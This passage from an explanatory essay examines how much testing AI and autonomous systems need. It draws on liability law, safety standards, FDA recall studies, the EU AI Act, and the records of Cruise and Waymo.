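American negligence law has a similar test without the extra factor. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor and sank, Judge Learned Hand reasoned that an owner is careless if:

burden of the precaution < probability of the harm × size of the loss

Under this formula, the hospital would be careless to skip the $60,000 test, which prevents $95,000 of expected harm. The full test would cost another $540,000 and prevent only $5,000 more. Neither the Hand formula nor a factor of 10 would require it if the hospital is right about the risk. Courts rarely have such precise numbers, and the hospital's 10% estimate is a guess that a judge might later reject.

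### Product liability

In a negligence case, the victim has to show that the maker was careless. Strict product liability removes that requirement, so a careful maker may still have to pay if the victim shows that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm.

The European Parliament and Council's *Liability for defective products* (2024) is a directive that extends product liability to software, including AI, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. EU member states are due to start applying it on 9 December 2026. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Makers cannot exclude their liability by contract. As long as they control the software, they also remain responsible for bad updates and for failing to supply updates needed to keep the product safe.

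Several provisions affect how much a company should test:

- A claimant with a plausible case can obtain relevant evidence from the company. If the company fails to disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or malfunctioned obviously in normal use.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may only have to show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.
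- A company can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. It is no defence that the company itself never looked.

The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of personal data. It does not impose liability for financial loss alone, discrimination or breaches of privacy, although other laws may cover them. The support chatbot that wrongly refuses a refund is therefore outside its scope, but a triage model whose error results in a patient deteriorating could be within it. The directive also counts anyone who develops a product for their own use as a manufacturer, so a hospital that builds its own model may not be exempt.

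The rules will not start evenly across Europe, because a directive works through national laws. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from late summer, reports that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished theirs. Germany's new law takes effect on 9 December, according to *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026). Five days before the deadline, Austria had not yet put a government bill before parliament, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026). Januschewsky, who builds software alone, thinks the new liability matters more to small developers than the EU's AI Act does. The European Commission proposed separate liability rules for AI in 2022 but withdrew the proposal in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green lawmakers called for new ones in October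 2026, while a leading centre-right member said the AI Act was enough.

American makers face a different uncertainty, because juries decide many of these cases. Marchant and Bazzi, in *Autonomous Vehicles and Liability* (2020), describe a 2017 crash in which a motorcyclist ran into a self-driving car operated by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi subsidiary. Police blamed only the motorcyclist, but General Motors settled. Self-driving cars can avoid crashes that people cannot, so after almost any crash a lawyer can argue that the car should have avoided it. Marchant and Bazzi conclude that makers' total liability could rise even as crashes fall.

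They also expect jurors to be more sympathetic to a company that complied with standards, which is another reason to validate. However, they list a manufacturer's own cost-benefit analysis among the things that reduce jurors' sympathy. Writing down the calculation that opens this section, with a dollar figure for each death, may therefore hurt a company in court. But the company still has to decide how much to test, and skipping the calculation would not make that decision safer.

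### What a crash cost Cruise

In October 2023, Cruise was one of the leading robotaxi companies. That month, a car struck a pedestrian in San Francisco, and a Cruise robotaxi then hit her and dragged her about 20 feet, The Autopian reported. California's utilities regulator alleged that Cruise covered up details of the crash for more than two weeks, according to the broadcaster KQED.

The direct penalties were modest. Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine, and GM paid the victim a "substantial settlement", according to CarSifu's *GM to exit loss-making Cruise robotaxi business*. Cruise lost $3.48 billion in 2023 (Wessling, 2024, *GM will no longer fund Cruise's robotaxi development*), which averages to the amount of the fine about every 75 minutes.

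Losing permission to operate was much worse for Cruise. Newser reported that California suspended the licence for Cruise's driverless fleet, the company's leaders were forced out and about a quarter of its staff lost their jobs. GM put in another $850 million in June 2024, then stopped funding the robotaxi business that December. By then GM had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, which had earned less than $500 million in revenue.

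The crash does not account for the whole $10 billion. Cruise had lost money for years, and GM executives kept promising for more than a year that the robotaxis would return, according to Mathews (2024). When GM gave up, it cited the time and resources needed to expand and an increasingly competitive market, as ABC News' *GM scraps Cruise's robotaxi service* (2024) reported. But the suspension took away time that Cruise badly needed, as it had planned to reach $1 billion in annual revenue by 2025. The false report probably made this worse in a way that more test miles would not have fixed, because a regulator that relies on a company's evidence has to be able to trust the company.

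### Why companies still have too little reason to validate

Despite the Cruise example, companies may have too little reason to be careful, mainly because much of the harm falls on outsiders. A pedestrian never agreed to the robotaxi company's terms and cannot punish it by choosing another taxi. The company's own L is what it expects to lose after a failure, which may be much less than the harm. If it expects an average death to cost it $1.4 million because some families never sue and others settle cheaply, the formula gives a testing bill of $90 million instead of $900 million. Losing a permit can raise the company's L again, but most AI products don't have permits.

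Investors' deadlines also discourage testing. Koopman argues in *The effect of AV company business models on safety* (2022) that venture capital can commit a company to a five-year timeline, which has proved far too short to develop self-driving cars and deploy them at scale. This pushes the company to show investors visible progress, especially by removing safety drivers. If the founders plan to sell the company or take it public, they may leave safety to the next owners. Koopman accepts that a company planning to run its cars for decades has a reason to make them safe, but he doesn't think profit is a sufficient incentive. He also notes that spending on the appearance of safety can bring a good return.

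Limited liability weakens the incentive further, because a company's owners can normally lose only what they put in. Suppose a start-up with $5 million has a 1% chance of causing $100 million of harm. The expected harm is $1 million, but the start-up's expected loss is only $50,000, so its owners would lose money on a $200,000 precaution that eliminated the risk, even though society would benefit. The EU directive allows but does not require member states to set up compensation schemes for victims of insolvent companies. Such a scheme would help victims but do little to make the start-up more careful unless companies paid into it according to their risk. Compulsory insurance could do more if insurers charged risky companies higher premiums.

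A company can also be too cautious. If it has to pay for crashes it did not cause, it may keep a safe car off the road. Marchant and Bazzi worry about this and call for some kind of public intervention so that lawsuits do not harm public safety.

### The case for not waiting

The best-known argument for releasing self-driving cars early comes from Nidhi Kalra, who also co-wrote *Driving to Safety*, and her RAND colleague David Groves. They modelled US road deaths in 500 possible futures. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of those futures.

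In the first scenario, Americans can buy self-driving cars from 2020, when the cars are 10% safer than the average human driver. By 2035 the cars are about 90% safer, and 40 years after their introduction they account for 80% of miles driven. They save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the second, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. People then adopt them faster, but the cars save only 580,000 lives by 2070. The 20-year delay results in 520,000 more deaths, a crude average of 26,000 for each year of delay.

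Early release saved more lives than waiting in the long term in every future that Kalra and Groves examined, and in most of them in the short term too. A passage of their report quoted in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* estimates that releasing cars when they are 10% safer, instead of waiting until they are 75% to 90% safer, would save thousands of lives over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30.

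A car that is 10% safer saves few lives at first. If such cars drove a tenth of all miles, they would prevent about 1% of road deaths, or roughly 370 of the 37,000 in 2016. Most of the projected benefit depends on the assumption that the cars improve much faster once many are on the road. This seemed reasonable in 2017, when the cars learned largely from driving and only small test fleets were doing it. If developers can learn as much from simulation or a few thousand cars, mass release adds less. The 2020 scenario also never happened. Marchant and Bazzi noted that year that consumers could not buy any car that drove itself without constant supervision.

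A bigger difficulty is that nobody can tell from road deaths whether a new car is 10% safer. By the RAND calculation in the previous section, even a 20% improvement takes 11 billion miles to detect. Kalra and Groves acknowledge that there is no accepted way to tell when a car has reached a given level of safety. A regulator therefore has to decide whether to release a car that might be 10% safer or 10% more dangerous. If it were 10% more dangerous and drove a tenth of all miles, it would cause about 370 extra deaths a year. Releasing the car would still be a good gamble if such cars improved quickly, but the people who died in the meantime might have been safer without them.

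Public reaction could also reverse the result. Kalra warned that a backlash after a crash, even one involving a relatively safe car, could stop the industry and cause the greatest loss of life in the long run. She thought the right standard was probably between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. Six years later Cruise lost its California licence after a crash that began when another car hit a pedestrian, although other companies kept operating. RAND disclosed that Kalra's husband had co-founded Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, and said that neither he nor the companies he had worked for had influenced the report.

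None of this justifies skipping validation. Kalra and Groves argued about how safe a car should have to be, and the robotaxi's limit in the table is already close to the human death rate. A regulator that demanded a tenth of that rate would delay the cars and raise the cost of the evidence tenfold, to $9 billion.

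## How do regulated fields decide how much assurance to demand?

Regulators usually sort systems into grades, called integrity levels in safety standards, by the harm a failure could do, and require a fixed set of assurance work for each grade. They seldom work out a tolerable failure rate from scratch for each product. The software that moves an airliner's control surfaces requires the most demanding work, while the software that shows films to the passengers requires almost none.

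When software is graded by what would happen if it failed, its maker knows early what evidence it will need and doesn't have to argue over the value of a life. But the grade doesn't measure how likely that particular software is to fail.

### How three standards set the level

Under DO-178C, the aircraft software standard, engineers assign software a level based on the worst effect a fault in it could have on the flight. If a fault could help bring down the aircraft, the software is Level A, the strictest. Each level has a list of objectives, such as showing that tests cover every requirement, and at higher levels someone other than the developer has to check more of them.

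IEC 61508, the general standard for industrial control systems, starts from how much risk a protective system has to remove. In the IEC example from the first section, a device must cut accidents at a plant from one in 10 years to one in 800, so it can fail at most one in 80 times that the plant needs it. That puts it in level 1, which covers devices that fail between once in 10 and once in 100 times. If the owner would accept only one accident in 8,000 years, the limit would be one failure in 800, which is level 2.

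ISO 26262, the standard for cars, scores each hazard on severity (up to 3), how often the car is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous (up to 4), and how hard it would be for the driver to keep control (up to 3). The standard combines the scores with a lookup table, but adding them gives the same answer. A steering fault that could kill someone (3) in a situation that arises on almost every trip (4) scores 1 for control if nearly every driver could easily correct it. The total is 8, which is level B. In a driverless car with the same steering hardware, nobody is there to correct the fault, so it scores 3 for control and the total rises to 10, which is the stricter level D.

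| | DO-178C: worst effect of a fault, and number of objectives | IEC 61508: dangerous failures per hour, for systems in continuous use | ISO 26262: total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most demanding | A, catastrophic: 71 | Level 4: below 1 in 100 million | D: 10 |
| | B, hazardous: 69 | Level 3: below 1 in 10 million | C: 9 |
| | C, major: 62 | Level 2: below 1 in 1 million | B: 8 |
| | D, minor: 26 | Level 1: below 1 in 100,000 | A: 7 |
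| No special demands | E, no safety effect: 0 | No level | 6 or less |

Each industry built its own scale, so levels in the same row are not equivalent. The National Academies committee suggests that traffic lights might need level 1 of IEC 61508 and fly-by-wire flight controls level 4, although in practice aircraft software follows DO-178C.

The standards also define their levels differently. IEC 61508 attaches failure rates to its levels and recommends statistical testing of software, most strongly at level 4. DO-178C warns that developing software to a level does not give it a failure rate, as Daniels and Tudor point out. A Level A certificate therefore means that the developer did the required work and an authority accepted it, without anyone having measured how often the software fails.

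### What a higher level costs

There are no good public figures for how total cost rises with assurance level. The multipliers people cite come mostly from consultants and toolmakers, usually without supporting project data. They also depend on what a team would have done anyway, since a careful team already does much of the work the lower levels require.

An annex to IEC 61508, which Daniels and Tudor reproduce, lists how many hours of failure-free operation would qualify existing software for each safety level with 95% confidence. Level 1 requires 3 million hours, and each level after that requires ten times more, up to 3 billion for level 4. These figures follow the rule of three: each is three divided by the strictest hourly failure rate in the level's range. A company running 1,000 copies around the clock could accumulate the hours for level 1 in about four months, but level 4 requires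 as many hours as the aviation target discussed earlier, which is impractical. This is partly why developers at the top levels rely mainly on how they build and check the software.

The number of objectives is a poor guide to the work involved. Level A has only two more than Level B, but one of them is modified condition/decision coverage, a demanding test of the program's decisions. Suppose a train door may open only if the train has stopped, it is at a platform, and the driver has pressed a button. Level B requires only two tests of this decision, one in which the door opens and one in which it stays shut. Level A also requires the tester to show that each of the three conditions can change the outcome by itself, which takes at least four tests. A decision with ten conditions needs two tests at Level B and at least eleven at Level A. The increase is smaller over a whole program because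 most decisions in ordinary code have few conditions.

Reaching a given level of assurance can also take less work as tools improve. Daniels and Tudor describe a 2018 trial at the University of Warwick in which three people, each using a different method, looked for 48 errors planted in designs for car software. All three found every error, but the person using a tool based on formal proof took 60–80% less time, in one case 10 hours where another method took 52. This is weak evidence, because the trial was small and Tudor's company makes the tool.

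### Does the paperwork make anything safer?

Critics often complain that integrity levels reward documentation. A developer can meet all 71 objectives without anyone learning how often the software will fail, and an auditor can check a document more easily than the judgement behind it. Littlewood and Strigini made the statistical version of this objection in 1993, arguing that certifying airliner software on grounds other than measured reliability "falls far short of providing the assurance needed".

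Aviation's record, described earlier, suggests that the objectives are more than paperwork. In nearly 30 years, no passenger airliner was lost because such software departed from its requirements. About 27,000 commercial jets were in service when Daniels and Tudor wrote, and ordinary programming errors should have caused some of them to crash if the objectives had no effect.

I think this reply is strong but answers a narrower objection. The record shows that the aviation system works as a whole, and that system includes pilots, backup equipment and accident investigators as well as DO-178C. There is no comparison fleet built without the standard, so nobody knows how much it contributes to the record or which of its 71 objectives could be dropped.

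The record also leaves out errors in the requirements, which the standard is worse at catching. Daniels and Tudor give several examples. In 1993 an Airbus A320 ran off the end of a runway in Warsaw, partly because its software followed a requirement not to deploy the ground spoilers and reverse thrust until both main landing gear legs registered the aircraft's weight. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the requirements let one faulty sensor trigger a system that pushed the nose down. Boeing had also classed an unwanted activation of that system as less than catastrophic. When engineers misjudge the consequence of a failure, they assign the software the wrong level, and doing all the work for that level doesn't correct the mistake.

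### Why machine learning fits these standards badly

Aviation's record comes from software that people wrote to a specification. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 217 papers and concluded that no method yet existed for certifying machine learning. A machine learning algorithm derives rules from examples instead of following rules that programmers wrote, so a specification would have to cover the data and the training process as well as the code.

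This undermines the basic method of DO-178C, in which developers trace each requirement to the code that implements it and to the tests that check it. As the first section noted, nobody can write down which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian. Even for a requirement as simple as "detect cyclists", no engineer can identify which of the millions of parameters implement it.

Code coverage also loses most of its meaning for neural networks. The code that runs a trained network is mostly a short routine that multiplies and adds numbers. Processing a single photograph can execute nearly every line, so a tester could report almost complete coverage after one test. But the network's behavior depends on its parameters, and the test reveals almost nothing about how it will treat the next photograph.

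The National Academies committee adds that a network can't be trusted on inputs unlike its training data, and that it is hard to tell which inputs those are. Any two photographs differ in so many pixels that "similar to the training data" has no obvious definition. Changes to an image too small for a person to notice can also cause gross errors. In one well-known case, a network identified an altered picture of a school bus as an ostrich.

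The error rates also differ greatly. The committee calls a 5% error rate on a standard image test excellent, whereas the strictest level of IEC 61508 requires failure rates around one in a billion. The comparison is loose, because the first rate is per image and the second is dangerous failures per hour. Still, a camera taking ten pictures a second takes 36,000 an hour, so a 5% error rate would mean 1,800 mistakes an hour. Most would do no harm if the system combined several pictures and sensors before acting. The committee concludes that statistical learning alone essentially cannot close the gap, so engineers have to design the rest of the system to cope with frequent mistakes in perception.

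Some of the older alternatives are too vague to replace the levels. ISO 21448 covers cars that have no fault but become dangerous in situations their designers did not foresee. This suits machine learning better, but Tambon and colleagues note that the standard has no strict criteria for problems such as unfamiliar inputs. The US Federal Aviation Administration proposed replacing the long list of objectives with three properties: the developer has defined the right behaviour, the system behaves that way in foreseeable conditions, and anything else in the system does no unacceptable harm. These aims are sensible, but hard for an authority to enforce without a checklist. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), from Britain's Institution of Engineering and Technology, says that AI cannot show compliance with conventional good practice, so developers need other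 safety arguments, but that there were no generally agreed norms for judging them.

Newer documents focus on data and training. In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, on AI in road vehicles, as a publicly available specification, which is more provisional than a full ISO standard. Carmakers that follow it set safety requirements for the AI component, show that their training and test data suit the operational domain, argue that the remaining errors are tolerable, and monitor the system in use.

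The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first guidance on machine learning in 2021, for systems that assist people, and extended it in 2024 to systems that work with people as a team. EASA asks for "learning assurance", evidence that the data are complete and representative and that the model performs well on data it has not seen. In November 2025 it opened a consultation on a formal regulatory proposal. Since 2019, the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE have been jointly developing a process standard for machine learning in aircraft (ARP6983/ED-324), which focuses on models that stop learning before they enter service. These efforts give developers a better list of tasks, but they do not yet have a safety record like DO-178C's to show that the list is good enough.

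### Medicine as a test of whether validation matters

Medicine offers better evidence on this question, because regulators have let hundreds of AI products onto the market with very different amounts of validation. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) puts medical devices into three classes. Class I covers low-risk products such as bandages, most of which need no review before sale. Class III covers products such as pacemakers and normally requires clinical evidence. Most AI devices are in class II, between the two. *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* counts more than 878 AI devices authorised by March 2024.

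A class II device usually reaches the market through the 510(k) route, which requires the maker to show that it is "substantially equivalent" to a device already on sale. This doesn't always require a clinical study. The older device may itself have been cleared by comparison with a still older one, and perhaps none of them had a rigorous trial. The FDA even allows makers to use a voluntarily recalled device as the comparison.

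*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) examined the public summaries of all 903 AI devices that the FDA had listed by August 2024. Of these, 877 came through 510(k) and only 24 through the two routes for novel or high-risk devices. So very few AI products face the clinical trial that the first section described as a condition for novel devices.

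The summaries reported a clinical study for 505 devices, or 56%. They stated that there was no study for 218 and didn't specify for 180. Many of the studies were weak. Only 41 were prospective, meaning researchers followed patients forward in time, and another 12 were randomised trials. At least 193 used existing records, and 259 summaries did not give the design. A later count, *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, adds that accurate readings of scans don't show that patients do better.

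#### Did the untested devices fail more often?

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall database. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of them, for a total of 182 recalls. The most common cause was an error in diagnosis or measurement, which accounted for 109 recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for 510(k) devices in general.

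Lee and colleagues found that devices with no reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjusting for medical specialty, type of company and whether the FDA had cleared the device before 2020. The difference is large and in the direction one would expect if validation catches faults before sale.

However, the type of company mattered more. Devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds of a recall, and these companies accounted for 53% of the devices but 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push them to launch too early. The gap may also arise because large companies sell more units, which gives faults more chances to appear, and have better systems for finding and reporting them. A device with no recalls may be safe, or it may have too few users for anyone to have noticed a problem. The study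 also relied on public summaries, which may omit some of the testing that makers did. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the study's numbers.

A follow-up supports the raw pattern but weakens the case that missing studies cause recalls. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, used the same 903 devices as Windecker and colleagues, of which manufacturers had recalled 43:

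| Clinical study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| None conducted | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Not specified | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

But recalls were also more common among products that combined software with hardware (12.1%) than among software alone (2.1%), and Lee and colleagues did not adjust for this difference. A scanner can be recalled for an electrical fault that no clinical study of its AI would have found. When Ren and colleagues adjusted for this and many other features, a typical device had an estimated 4.9% chance of recall in its first year without a study and 3.7% with one. Both estimates were very uncertain. Devices whose summaries did not specify whether there was a study had 1.39 times the recall rate of devices with one, but the 95% interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52, which includes 1, meaning no difference. Ren and colleagues still describe this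 as an increased risk because they use that term whenever the estimated probability of an increase is at least 80%.

By a rough calculation, the adjustment reduces the number of recalls that validation might have prevented from about 20 to about 8. The 398 devices without a reported study had 30 recalls, and at the other devices' unadjusted recall rate they would have had about 10. The method that Ren and colleagues used also shrinks weak effects towards zero, and with only 43 recalls it could hide a real one. I think that clinical validation probably prevents some recalls, but that the figure of 2.8 overstates its effect. Both studies used the FDA's list of AI devices, so they are not independent confirmations.

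In the follow-up, the most commonly reported type of problem with the recalled devices involved how people used them. This supports testing in real clinics, because a test on stored scans can't show that a nurse will misread the screen.

#### Do hospitals test the models themselves?

Hospitals could make up for some of the missing evidence by testing a model on their own patients. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports a national survey in which 71% of US hospitals used predictive AI in 2024. Of those hospitals, 82% had checked at least some of their models for accuracy, and 71% had checked all or most. For bias, the figures were 74% and 57%. After installation, 58% monitored all or most of their models.

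An earlier study, reported by Healthcare Dive, was less encouraging. Only 61% of hospitals using such models had tested their accuracy on local data, and 44% had tested for bias. The difference may be partly due to how the studies defined testing, since the share checking all or most models for bias in Chang and colleagues' 2023 data was also 44%. But that share rose to 57% a year later, so some of the progress seems real.

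These figures probably overstate how well hospitals test their AI. About half of the hospitals surveyed in 2024 responded, usually through the person in charge of computer systems, and 15% of the hospitals using AI did not know whether anyone had checked its accuracy. The survey also counts a brief check in a spreadsheet the same as a careful study of 3,000 patients. Hospitals with high operating margins and those in larger groups were more likely to test, as we would expect from the arithmetic in the previous section.

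Hospitals are also adopting generative AI quickly. In 2025, 77% used it, more than double the share a year before, according to *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026). The most common use was drafting notes from recorded conversations with patients. A written note is harder to test than a risk score because many different notes are acceptable and a note can be wrong in many ways.

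### The EU AI Act

The European Union has extended grading by consequence to AI in general. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official guide to the law, sets out four tiers:

- **Unacceptable risk.** The law bans nine practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition at work or school.
- **High risk.** This covers AI that could seriously affect health, safety or fundamental rights, such as software for robot-assisted surgery, exam scoring, sorting job applications or deciding who gets a loan.
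- **Limited risk.** The main duty is transparency, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine.
- **Minimal risk.** The law adds no specific duties.

Of the four products in the first section, the support chatbot is subject to transparency duties under the Act and the document summariser to essentially none. The Act explicitly lists emergency patient triage as high-risk. Driverless taxis are regulated mainly under vehicle approval law instead.

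The tiers are broader than the integrity levels of engineering standards. Software that sorts job applications is in the same tier as software that helps a robot operate, although only the second can kill anyone directly. The tiers are this broad because they are meant to protect rights as well as safety, but a developer can't determine from the tier alone how much testing is enough.

Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must identify its risks, reduce them and judge the remaining risk acceptable. It must test the system against measures and thresholds it chose beforehand, and use relevant and sufficiently representative data. It must also keep technical documents and logs, make human oversight possible, and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and security. The Act does not define "appropriate" with a number. Providers of most stand-alone systems can carry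 out the required assessment themselves, so there may be no outsider to challenge a lenient threshold before the system goes on sale.

Most of these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Council of the EU gave its final approval to an amendment on 29 June, according to the law firm Garrigues, and it entered into force on 27 July, less than a week before the deadline, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports. The main dates are now:

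| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| First eight bans | February 2025 |
| Ban on AI that makes non-consensual sexual images or child abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for hiring, education and credit | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices and machinery | 2 August 2028 |

A triage model could therefore have either of the last two dates, depending on whether it counts as a medical device.

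The delay was partly because the technical standards were not ready. Companies that follow an official harmonised standard are legally presumed to comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, explains that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and the rest were still in development. A company preparing a high-risk system today can therefore follow a standard for quality management, but it still has to decide for itself how many errors are acceptable and how many tests would show that the system meets that limit.

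## What evidence do robotaxi companies gather, and has it been borne out?

Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, had to set its own error limits long before any standard could provide them. It has published an unusual amount about how it decides whether new driving software is safe enough, and its cars have now driven far enough for outsiders to check some of the results.

### How Waymo approves a release

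Waymo reviews the evidence against twelve criteria before it deploys a safety-relevant software update, enters a new area or introduces a new vehicle. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025), written entirely by Waymo employees, describes these criteria. Waymo says in *Safe to Deploy*, a blog post about the paper, that no autonomous vehicle company had shared this much detail about its safety processes before.

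The criteria fall into four rough groups:

| Group | Criteria | What reviewers look at |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering | System safety, cybersecurity, verification and validation, severity of bugs, risk management | Whether engineers have looked for hazards, tested the requirements and dealt with known problems |
| Crashes | Collision avoidance, predicted collision risk, vulnerable road users, high-severity situations | How often the car is likely to crash, how badly, and into whom |
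| Conduct in traffic | Impeded progress, rules of the road | Whether the car blocks traffic, gets stranded or breaks traffic law |
| Operation | Field safety | Whether staff can spot new dangers and suspend the service |

Waymo tests the software's collision avoidance in conflicts that another road user starts, such as a car pulling out of a side street. It compares the result with a model of how an unimpaired driver watching the danger would have responded. This benchmark is demanding because many real crashes involve drivers who are drunk or looking at their phones. Waymo scores the software on whether it avoids more collisions than the model driver and how severe the remaining ones are. Each group of scenarios has its own pass mark.

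For predicted collision risk, the benchmark is instead the crash rates of human drivers. Waymo estimates how many collisions the new release would have per million miles at each level of severity. It combines collisions that happened on the road with simulated ones, which engineers create by working out how near misses might have ended. It then compares the total with a human rate adjusted to similar conditions.

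As an example with invented numbers, suppose human drivers have 4 injury crashes per million miles, and the new release has 3 predicted crashes in 5 million miles, or 0.6 per million. Because three is a small count, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is higher, at about 1.6 per million. Even at that limit, the release looks much safer than a human driver. However, the limit accounts only for chance. If the simulator makes other drivers brake more readily than they do in real life, the estimate will be too low, and running more simulations won't correct it.

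Much of the data also comes from earlier software releases. Favarò and colleagues include past driving when they consider it still relevant to the new release, and say that their confidence depends on the type of data. Selecting data this way is reasonable, because each update makes old test miles less informative, but it relies on engineers knowing which behaviour an update has changed.

Each criterion has an owner who writes a report on the release. A steering committee of senior leaders reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation, and a Safety Board makes the decision. The board can also limit where the software operates, how fast it spreads through the fleet, and how many miles the fleet may drive with it in each city. The board weighs the criteria together, and none automatically overrides the others, although Favarò and colleagues report that a single event has sometimes blocked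 a whole deployment.

Waymo sets numerical targets before each review but left them out of the paper. One criterion, for example, refers to situations that make up more than "X%" of a group. Without the numbers, an outsider can't tell from the paper whether a release that barely passed would be ten times safer than a human driver or only slightly safer. Favarò and colleagues say that industry and regulators first need to agree on what to measure, and they may be right. The people who check the safety case also work for Waymo, though in a separate team from those who run the tests.

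### What the evidence costs

Nobody outside Alphabet knows how much Waymo spends on validation, because Alphabet reports Waymo's financial results together with those of its other ventures. Vendors of testing tools sometimes claim that validation accounts for more than half the cost of developing a self-driving car, but they benefit from a high figure, and no robotaxi company has published accounts that confirm the claim. The share would also depend on how a company classifies its spending, since the same test drive can produce training data, expose bugs and count as evidence of safety.

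Waymo's overall scale is clearer. It announced funding rounds of $5.6 billion in 2024 and $16 billion in February 2026. Its fleet had 4,488 driverless vehicles in November 2026, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). If those cars drove around the clock at the pace RAND assumed for its fleet of 100, they would cover 275 million miles in a little over three months.

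Test driving is probably a small part of the total cost. Companies drove just over 9 million test miles in California in the year to November 2025, according to a California State Assembly paper. At the $3 a mile assumed earlier for a robotaxi, that would cost about $27 million. Engineers, simulation and the cars must cost far more. The same paper lists 36 companies with permits to test with a driver, down from a peak of 58, and six with permits to test without one. Waymo was the only company with a permit for commercial deployment.

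Approval also takes time. California's DMV approved a larger operating area and a new vehicle for Waymo in November 2025. Waymo could not carry paying passengers under that approval until the California Public Utilities Commission accepted its passenger safety plan, which covers matters such as hostile people outside the car and children riding alone. The commission asked for more information in May 2026 and approved the plan in August, almost nine months after the DMV's decision (*Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*, 2026). San Diego's transit agency had objected that stopped robotaxis could block its trolley tracks. The commission's staff did not rule on whether this was likely, because the DMV is responsible for whether the cars can operate safely on the road.

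### Waymo's crash record

In September 2026 Waymo reported that its cars had 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82% (Slashdot, *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*, 2026). *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (Loupia, 2026) reports that the figures cover 271 million driverless miles and that the gap was larger for pedestrians and cyclists.

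If 841 fewer injury crashes is an 82% reduction, human drivers would have had about 1,026 and Waymo had about 185, or 3.8 per million miles compared with 0.7. Chance could easily move a count of 185 by 14% in either direction, which would put the reduction somewhere between 79% and 85%. Chance therefore can't explain the result, and the main uncertainty is the human benchmark.

Waymo builds the benchmark from police crash records and traffic estimates for the areas where it operates. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and adds an allowance for injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Waymo's count of its own cars' crashes includes those that other drivers caused. The allowance for unreported crashes is open to dispute because nobody can observe them directly. But even if the benchmark should be a third lower, Waymo's cars would still have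 had 73% fewer injury crashes. The benchmark would have to be more than five times too high for Waymo's cars to be no safer than human drivers.

The right comparison is harder to settle because it depends on who would otherwise be driving. The human average includes drivers who are drunk, exhausted or driving old cars with poor brakes. A sober taxi driver in a new car would crash less often than average, so Waymo's advantage over such a driver is probably smaller than 82%.

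An outside study found a smaller but still large difference. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, counted 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a 68% reduction, over about 50 million miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*. The headline of Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) suggests that Austin was an exception. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, objects that crash data on autonomous vehicles are much harder to sort through than data on human drivers. That is a good reason to distrust the exact percentage, but sorting errors would have to be enormous to remove a threefold difference.

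Waymo's figures are also relevant to the earlier worry that an automated car might have fewer crashes but deadlier ones. The company reports 95% fewer serious crashes, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026). If that holds up, its crashes are both rarer and less severe than human drivers'. However, serious crashes are much less common than minor ones, so this percentage is based on fewer events.

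### Does 271 million miles pass the RAND test?

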